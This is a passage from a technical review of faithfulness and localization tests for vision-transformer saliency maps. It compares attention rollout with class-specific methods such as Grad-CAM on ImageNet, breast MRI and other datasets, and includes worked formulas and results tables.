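| Pets | 0.297 | 1.00 | 0.313–0.350 | 1.00 | 0.315–0.328 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.014 | 0.83 | 0.009–0.026 | 0.80 | 0.016–0.023 |

On the pet photographs, both ViTs classified almost perfectly, but their maps were hardly better placed than random ones. The pneumothorax scores are far worse, though much of the difference is due to the small masks, which cover only 1.4 percent of the image on average.

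The second score, dual-polarity precision, averages the share of positive values inside the mask and the share of negative values outside it. Random signed maps score 0.5. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP scored within about 0.005 of that on all three collections.

Larger networks usually did not do better. Cedro and Chlebus made 90 comparisons between sizes of the same kind of network, and the largest one scored significantly better in only 11. In 31 others, the sizes differed significantly but a smaller network matched or beat the largest. The remaining 48 showed no significant difference. Pretraining had no consistent effect either. It improved localization in 15 of 60 comparisons, while in 15 others the networks trained from scratch did as well or better.

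Most of the pattern in these poorly placed maps disappeared when Cedro and Chlebus randomized the network's weights, so the maps do depend on the network. Either the methods misrepresent what the classifiers use, or the classifiers use something outside the masks. Cedro and Chlebus suggest the second explanation for pneumothorax, but a localization score cannot show which is correct.

### Centred objects and evidence in the background

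Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a map that is always bright in the middle scores well without depending on the image. Suppose an object is a square covering the central quarter of a picture, and a fixed map marks a slightly larger central square, with sides 0.6 times the length of the picture's. The IoU is 0.25/0.36 = 0.69 for the object and 0.64/0.75 = 0.85 for the background, so the mIoU is 77 percent. If the object moves sideways by a fifth of the picture's width, the mIoU is still 54 percent, close to rollout's 55.42 percent on ImageNet-Segmentation.

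Given these figures, rollout's score needs to be compared with that of a central blob. Rollout may still have done better than the blob, because real objects are less regular. A simple control is to score each rollout map against the mask for a different photograph. The score that remains comes from general tendencies of the maps, such as a bright centre, and only the drop from 55.42 is evidence that the maps follow the image.

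Tests against human gaze probably have the same weakness, since people also tend to look at the middle of a picture. *There is More to Attention* compared maps with recordings of where people looked in 284 photographs of Mexican buildings. Rollout, which ignores the class, again did about as well as Grad-CAM, which uses it, with average correlations with gaze of 0.41 and 0.39. The paper's own class-specific method averaged 0.49. The standard deviation across images was about 0.17 for each method.

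The other confound is that a classifier may rely on the background, as in Petsiuk and colleagues' example of the car on a road. A pneumothorax classifier, for instance, might have learned to detect the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. If the tube supplies 70 percent of the evidence and the lung 30 percent, a faithful map puts only 30 percent of its total inside the lung mask. A map that traces the lung perfectly would hide the classifier's reliance on the tube, which a hospital would need to know about.

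Covering the masked region and rerunning the classifier would help in judging maps that fall outside the mask. If the score for "pneumothorax" barely falls, the network has enough evidence elsewhere in the image, and such a map may be right. If the score collapses, the network depends on the masked region, and a map that leaves it out is probably wrong. As in any deletion test, the score can depend on what fills the covered region.

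### A test that requires the named object

The grid pointing game avoids most of these problems. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) builds 500 three-by-three grids of pictures. For each grid, it draws nine classes at random and takes the most confidently classified picture from each class that no earlier grid has used. The target is the whole picture, not just the object in it, so evidence from the picture's background counts as correct. If the pictures are in random order, a map that is always bright in the middle gains nothing on average.

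Rollout's score needs no experiment if the tester scores all nine classes in each grid. Let *s*<sub>c</sub> be the share of the rollout map that falls on the picture of class *c*. The map is the same for every class and its shares add up to 1, so its average score is

$$\frac{1}{9}\sum_{c=1}^{9} s_c = \frac{1}{9}$$

The score is 11 percent for every grid and every set of weights, the same as for a completely flat map. Any class-agnostic method gets this score, however well it finds objects. A method can score higher only if its map changes with the class and shifts towards the right picture.

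Combining nine pictures in a grid produces an unnatural image. At the usual resolution, a ViT-B/16 divides the combined image into 14 by 14 patches, so each picture gets fewer than five patches per side. Enlarging the combined image avoids this but requires position embeddings that the network did not learn in training. Either change could make the network behave differently than it does on a single photograph.

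Photographs with two separate objects are a more natural alternative, if the tester names each object in turn. A class-agnostic map has only one maximum, so it can point to the named object in at most half of the trials. Selvaraju and colleagues extended the pointing game by making maps for a network's top five predictions and letting a method reject a class if its map's maximum was too low. Rollout has the same maximum for all five classes, so it must accept all of them or none.

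Two numbers would separate finding any object from finding the named one. Let *m*<sub>A</sub>(*e*) and *m*<sub>B</sub>(*e*) be the shares of map *e* that lie on objects A and B, and let *e*<sub>A</sub> and *e*<sub>B</sub> be the maps for the two classes. The first number, averaged over the two maps, is the share that lies on either object:

$$F = \tfrac12\big[m_A(e_A) + m_B(e_A) + m_A(e_B) + m_B(e_B)\big]$$

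The second measures how far the map moves towards an object when the tester names it:

$$D = \tfrac12\big[m_A(e_A) - m_A(e_B) + m_B(e_B) - m_B(e_A)\big]$$

Suppose the "dog" map has 0.6 of its total on the dog and 0.1 on the cat, while the "cat" map has 0.2 on the dog and 0.5 on the cat. Then *F* is 0.7 and *D* is 0.4. A rollout map with 0.4 on the dog and 0.3 on the cat has the same *F*, but its *D* is 0. *What Helps—and What Hurts* ran deletion tests on two-class photographs from VOC and COCO. Both collections include object outlines, so *F* and *D* could be computed on the same images.

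## Whether maps that pass the checks are more faithful

The class specificity check and the randomization test compare a method's maps with one another, without changing the image to see how the model responds. They therefore do not show whether the highlighted regions influence the model's output, and neither does a localization score.

### Four combinations of passing and being faithful

In the dog and cat example, a map of each patch's contribution to each logit passes both checks and is faithful. For "dog", it gives the dog patch +0.6 and the cat patch −0.4, and for "cat", it gives the dog patch −0.4 and the cat patch +0.8. Randomizing the head also changes the map.

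Now reverse every sign. The map for "dog" gives −0.6 to the dog patch and +0.4 to the cat patch, which is exactly the wrong order. It still passes both checks, and by the same margin as the correct map, because reversing two maps leaves their similarity unchanged:

$$\rho(-a,\,-b) = \rho(a,\,b)$$

This holds for rank correlation, cosine similarity and SSIM. A check that only compares a method's maps with one another therefore gives the same result for a correct method and its exact opposite.

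A faithful map can also fail these checks. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "dog" and "cat", so their probabilities always add up to one. Removing the dog patch lowers the probability of "dog" by 0.3 and raises that of "cat" by 0.3. Removing the cat patch lowers the probability of "cat" by 0.4 and raises that of "dog" by 0.4. A map showing the size of each effect gives the dog patch 0.3 and the cat patch 0.4 for both classes. It fails the class check because it is the same for both classes, but it correctly shows how much each patch matters. A correct map can also fail the randomization test. In Yona and Greenfeld's handwritten digit example, such a map may highlight the digit whether or not the network is trained.

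| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Signed contributions to each class's logit | The same map with every sign reversed |
| Fails | Size of each patch's effect in a two-class classifier | Output of an edge detector |

The two-class example also shows that whether a map counts as faithful depends on the definition of faithfulness. The map of effect sizes meets Poolpol and colleagues' requirement that a map show which regions affect the output. But it would score poorly on a deletion test for "dog", because the test would remove the cat patch first and the probability of "dog" would rise. Deletion tests measure whether regions support one class, which is narrower than whether they affect the output.

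Some definitions of faithfulness leave out influence. Kurek and colleagues examined a 2024 proposal that defines a "faithful" ViT as one whose top-scoring regions and predictions stay nearly the same under small changes to the image. They object that this measures only stability and would rather call such a network robust. A map that was identical for every image would meet the condition on maps. Rollout was the most stable of the 13 methods that Nishankar and colleagues tested on a ViT-B/16, with a sensitivity to small input changes of 0.090, against 0.186 for the runner-up, RISE. Rollout's maps were also nearly flat, so their stability is not evidence that they are right.

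### The breast MRI study

In September 2026, Poolpol and colleagues tested how much class information contributes to faithfulness by removing it from a class-specific method and repeating the deletion test. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labeled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", and split them by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing.

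Their classifier treats a three-dimensional scan as a stack of slices. A pretrained ViT extracts features from each slice, and a second transformer combines the slices into one prediction. The classifier was correct on 57 percent of the test samples. It did best on malignant cases, but found only 53 percent of them.

The study compared seven methods. Last-layer attention and rollout don't use the class. Gradient Attention Rollout, Grad-SAM and GMAR combine attention weights with class gradients in different ways. The other two are Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies features and gradients position by position instead of averaging the gradients first. For each class-specific method, the team built a class-agnostic version by averaging its maps for the three classes.

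The deletion test used attention masking to remove patches in steps of 5 percent and recorded the model's confidence. The table gives the areas under the confidence curves. It shows one of the two versions of GMAR, which had nearly equal scores.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Deletion, class-averaged | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion, class-averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
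| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Rollout | – | 0.413 | – | 0.565 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 | – | 0.562 |
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.505 | 0.505 |

Gradient Attention Rollout beats plain rollout by 0.077 on deletion. Averaging over classes removes 0.073 of that advantage, about 95 percent, and leaves the two methods nearly level. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the class-specific and averaged versions (0.318 to 0.355 and 0.392 to 0.425) don't overlap, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. Since the averaged version still uses gradients, the result suggests that gradients helped mainly by indicating which class each region supports. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that part of the advantage of class-specific methods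 comes from class information rather than from how the methods build a map.

However, class information does not fully explain how faithful a map is. The averaged version of Gradient Attention Rollout keeps 59 percent of the original's lead over a random order. Averaging the maps from Grad-SAM and GMAR did not lower their scores. Grad-SAM's class-specific score of 0.412 is practically the same as rollout's 0.413, so using the class does not by itself make a map more faithful.

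The averaged versions also use absolute values, so they count negative contributions, whereas the originals discard negative gradients. Suppose the dog and cat picture also contains a sofa patch that lowers both logits by 0.7. Discarding negative values gives the sofa a score of 0 for each class. Averaging absolute values gives 0.5 to the dog patch, 0.6 to the cat patch and 0.7 to the sofa, so deletion starts with a patch that supports neither class. Part of the worsening from 0.336 to 0.409 may therefore come from ignoring the sign. Averaging the maps without taking absolute values would test this, as would using absolute gradients in the map for a single class.

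Plain rollout works within one slice, so the team had to weight its maps by the second transformer's attention to each slice. The gradient methods needed no such step, which complicates the comparison.

The weak classifier limits the inference further. Poolpol and colleagues argue that an explanation should be faithful to a model however poor the model is. That makes the scores valid for this network, but, as the team acknowledges, it does not show that a stronger one would give the same ranking. With an accuracy of 0.57, the network misclassifies about 50 of the 116 test samples. The team notes that measuring confidence in the predicted class or the true class can affect such tests, but does not say which it used. The number of classes also matters, because with three classes, a third of the averaged map still comes from the target class, compared with a thousandth on ImageNet.

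### What replaces the removed patches

The same study repeated the deletion test for the class-specific methods with three other ways of removing a patch. The black and white fills used values beyond the range of any test image, and the minimum-intensity fill used the lowest value in the image being tested.

| Method | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
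| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |

With black patches, the methods' lead over a random order nearly disappears. HiResCAM does slightly worse than random with black patches but leads by 0.095 with attention masking. The minimum-intensity fill separates the methods from a random order almost as well as masking does, probably because dark background is normal in these scans.

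Poolpol and colleagues' table supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on the removal strategy. Gradient Attention Rollout ranks first with black patches, Grad-CAM ranks first with white and minimum-intensity patches, and the two tie under masking, but the gaps between them are at most 0.010, well within the confidence intervals. The other methods barely change rank. The position of the random order changes most, which affects the test's ability to show that a map contains any information. GMAR's score under masking is also uncertain, since it is 0.412 in this table but 0.445 in the main results.

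Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) had already shown in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* why blacked-out patches cause trouble. As they blacked out more patches of ImageNet photographs, a convolutional ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of an image blacked out, its predictions were largely unrelated to the picture. When they instead dropped the corresponding tokens from a small ViT, it mostly kept its original prediction or changed to a related one.

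They then removed the regions ranked highest by four explanations. Three were made with LIME, one each for the network itself, a network of the same design trained with a different seed, and the other architecture. The fourth was random. For the ResNet, predictions changed at about the same rate whichever explanation was used. For the ViT with dropped tokens, predictions changed fastest with its own explanation, followed by the one from the same design with a different seed. Removing regions ranked by the other architecture's explanation or the random one had little effect. This experiment links the question behind the randomization test directly to faithfulness, because it shows whether an explanation of one set of weights also works for another.

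Researchers disagree somewhat about how neutral token removal is. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) argues that a tester can discard tokens without causing any such bias. Jain and colleagues found that retraining a ViT with missing patches made little difference. But Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, consider training with random masking important, because a network trained only on complete images may respond oddly to partial ones. They fine-tune a copy of the network, giving it only some of the patches, until its probabilities match those the original gives for the whole image.

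The results may conflict because the teams measured different things. Jain and colleagues counted changes in the predicted class, while Covert and colleagues compared all the class probabilities, which can shift considerably before the prediction changes. A deletion curve records confidence, so the concern about probabilities applies to it. The drawback of fine-tuning is that the test is then run on a slightly different network from the one the map explains.

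### Two methods that both use the class

Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared Grad-CAM with Gradient Attention Rollout on a standard ViT, DeiT, a ViT pretrained with DINO, and Swin. Both methods use the class, so class use cannot explain any difference between them. They fine-tuned each network to recognize eight types of blood cell and, separately, to classify breast ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant. The tests used 520 blood cell images and 117 ultrasound images.

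Each cell of the table gives the deletion area and then the insertion area.

| Network | Blood cells: Grad-CAM | Blood cells: gradient rollout | Ultrasound: Grad-CAM | Ultrasound: gradient rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.60 / 0.44 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| DeiT | 0.38 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.62 |
| DINO | 0.27 / 0.75 | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.51 / 0.72 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
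| Swin | 0.82 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.50 |

In Barekatain and Glocker's 16 comparisons, Grad-CAM does better than gradient rollout in ten, worse in five and the same in one. Gradient rollout has the lower deletion area for the ViT and Swin on both sets of images. These results contradict the paper's claim that Grad-CAM consistently outperforms gradient rollout on all four networks.

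On blood cells, the two methods differ by 0.18 on deletion for the ViT and by 0.22 for Swin. Both methods are class-specific, so differences this large mean that passing the class check is weak evidence that a map is faithful. The Swin figures need particular caution because Swin has no class token for rollout to use. The study also has no random baseline, so a deletion area of 0.82 could be better or worse than chance.

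Poolpol and colleagues cite this work as further evidence that Grad-CAM and gradient rollout are the strongest class-specific methods, but it tested no other class-specific methods, so it cannot support that claim.

### SaCo, which compares groups of patches

Deletion tests remove patches cumulatively. By the time they reach the low-scoring patches, most of the image is gone, so they don't measure how those patches affect an otherwise intact image. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, proposed the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo) to avoid this problem. It assumes that higher-scoring regions should have larger effects, and that this matters more when the scores are further apart.

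The procedure sorts the pixels by score and divides them into *K* groups of equal size, usually ten. It adds up the scores in each group to get *s*. It then replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value, leaving the rest intact, and records the drop *d* in the probability of the predicted class. Finally, it compares every pair of groups:

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } d_i \ge d_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

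Group *i* has the higher scores in each pair. If its effect is at least as large as the other group's, the difference in score counts in the map's favour; otherwise the difference counts against the map. *F* ranges from −1 to 1.

For example, three groups might have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing each one might lower the probability by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10 respectively. The top group has the largest effect, so its pairs with the other two groups add their score differences, 0.3 and 0.5. The middle group has a smaller effect than the bottom one, so that pair subtracts 0.2. The total is 0.6, and dividing it by the sum of the three differences, 1.0, gives an *F* of 0.6. If the effects of the top and middle groups were swapped, *F* would be −0.6.

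Wu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of this with a photograph of a linnet, a small bird. They ranked its pixels by Chefer and colleagues' first method, by raw attention and at random. Cumulatively removing the top 30 percent lowered the confidence by more than 0.9 for every ranking, and removing more hardly changed it, so a cumulative measure gave all three high scores. Removing each group of pixels on its own showed how the rankings differed. For Chefer and colleagues' method, the effects closely followed the scores. For raw attention, the third to sixth groups had almost no effect despite their high rank. For the random map, all groups had similar effects, and *F* was close to zero.

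The table gives averages over three ViTs on ImageNet.

| Method | SaCo, 5 groups | SaCo, 10 groups | SaCo, 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' second method | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Chefer and colleagues' first method | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Raw attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
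| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |

Rollout does better than random maps, which score close to zero, so it contains information about what influences the prediction. It also does better than Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, which both use the target class. Partial LRP does better than rollout, although its deletion score hardly changes with the target class.

With ten groups, adding gradients raised SaCo from 0.184 to 0.378 for last-layer attention and from 0.245 to 0.456 for attention from all layers. Wu and colleagues take these gains to show the value of class-specific information. But a gradient also reflects the value vectors and the classifier head, and plain attention does not. A class-averaged version like those in the breast MRI study would separate these contributions, but no one has yet reported SaCo for one.

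SaCo also has weaknesses. Filling a group with the mean value can disturb the network, as other fills do. If a dog's head and body are each enough for the classification, removing either one alone changes little, and SaCo would treat both as unimportant. The formula also does not account for how much two effects differ, so a drop of 0.001 compared with 0 counts the same as a drop of 0.9 compared with 0. Because it uses only relative differences in score, it does not penalize a nearly flat map, which favors rollout.

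### Both kinds of test on the same network

Methods that do better on the randomization test, because their maps change more, are not always more faithful. On convolutional networks, Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backprop did better on faithfulness tests than methods whose maps changed more. *qZACH-ViT* reports both kinds of test for the same methods on a small transformer, so the two can be compared there. Its faithfulness scores are averages of 1,200 explanations, and its randomization results come from 28 images.

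| Method | Deletion | SaCo | Cosine after randomization | Top-patch overlap after randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.279 | 0.470 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Rollout | 0.302 | 0.304 | 0.861 | 0.259 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.310 | 0.220 | 0.628 | 0.225 |
| The network's own map | 0.339 | 0.207 | 0.963 | 0.109 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.341 | 0.188 | 0.919 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.356 | 0.089 | 0.999 | 0.096 |
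| Random map | 0.376 | 0.005 | not tested | not tested |

Deletion and SaCo rank the methods in the same order, but sensitivity to the weights does not predict that order. Across the six real methods, the rank correlation between how much the maps changed and their deletion score is 0.03 when change is measured by cosine similarity. It is −0.54 with top-patch overlap, meaning that maps that changed more tended to be less faithful. With only six methods, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be distinguishable from chance, so the data show no relationship in either direction.

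Rollout comes second on both faithfulness measures, ahead of several class-specific methods. On deletion, its lead over random maps is about three quarters as large as gradient-weighted rollout's. All the scores are for maps that explain the model's own prediction, and most images in these medical datasets have a single subject.

Other faithfulness measures can fail to distinguish between methods. Nishankar and colleagues used faithfulness correlation, which changes random sets of input values and checks whether sets with higher total scores have larger effects on the output. Across eight networks, every average lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while results for single images had a standard deviation of about 0.23. The methods did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.57). Each set contained 224 values, less than half a percent of the image, so the changes were probably too small to affect the output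 much. Rollout's score of −0.023 is therefore not evidence that it is unfaithful.

### What class invariance rules out

The limit that class invariance places on faithfulness can be calculated. Let *t*<sub>A</sub> and *t*<sub>B</sub> be the true effects of the patches on the scores of two classes, and let *r* be the correlation between them. Shift and scale each list of effects, and any candidate map *m*, to have a mean of zero and a length of one, so that a correlation is simply a dot product. The average correlation of a single map with both lists is then

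$$\tfrac12\,(m\cdot t_A + m\cdot t_B) \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\lVert t_A + t_B\rVert \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

No class-agnostic method can exceed this ceiling. For the husky and the malamute, whose contributions have a correlation of 0.79, the ceiling is just under 0.95, so one map can serve both breeds well. If the effects on the two classes are unrelated, the ceiling is 0.71. In the example with a dog patch and a cat patch, *r* is −1 and the ceiling is 0.

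A map that is the same for every class therefore cannot be faithful to each class's score when different regions support different classes. It also cannot show why the model preferred one class to another. This fits the results of *What Helps—and What Hurts*, where rollout fell much further behind on photographs with two labelled classes.

A class-invariant map can still be faithful for the predicted class alone, because the ceiling applies only to an average over classes. Most published tests measure only that class, often in images with one main object. Rollout matched Chefer and colleagues' method on single deletion on FunnyBirds, and Jia and colleagues found that rollout beat Grad-CAM on the same ViT on silicon wafers. A class-invariant map may also correctly show how strongly each region affects the output as a whole, regardless of the direction of the effect.

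The same limit applies to two networks that differ only in the classification head. Rollout gives them the same map for a given image, so the map can be faithful to both only to the extent that they rely on the same patches.

An experiment could measure how much class invariance reduces rollout's faithfulness, separately from rollout's other faults. It would use photographs with two separate objects and a ViT trained to handle missing patches. The tester would block patches through attention masking and record the effect on both classes' logits, which gives *t*<sub>A</sub>, *t*<sub>B</sub> and the ceiling for each photograph. Blocking one patch at a time would miss evidence that appears in several places. Shapley values avoid this by averaging a patch's effect over all combinations of the other patches. Covert and colleagues found that a standard sampling method needs more than 100,000 model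 evaluations per image to compute them, but a second ViT can learn to estimate them.

The experiment would then compare these effects with maps from plain rollout, gradient-weighted rollout, and a class-averaged version of gradient-weighted rollout that treats negative gradients the same way. If plain rollout came close to the ceiling, its lack of class specificity would be its only serious fault. If it fell far short, its omission of value vectors, its fixed residual share or its averaging over heads would matter more. If the class-averaged version fell to plain rollout's level, as it did on the MRI scans, class information would explain gradient weighting's advantage.

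The test could be extended to the weights by using maps from a second network that differs only in its training seed. If the second network's rollout maps matched the first network's measured effects as well as the first network's own maps did, rollout would be reflecting what such networks have in common, and its response to the particular weights would not make it more faithful.
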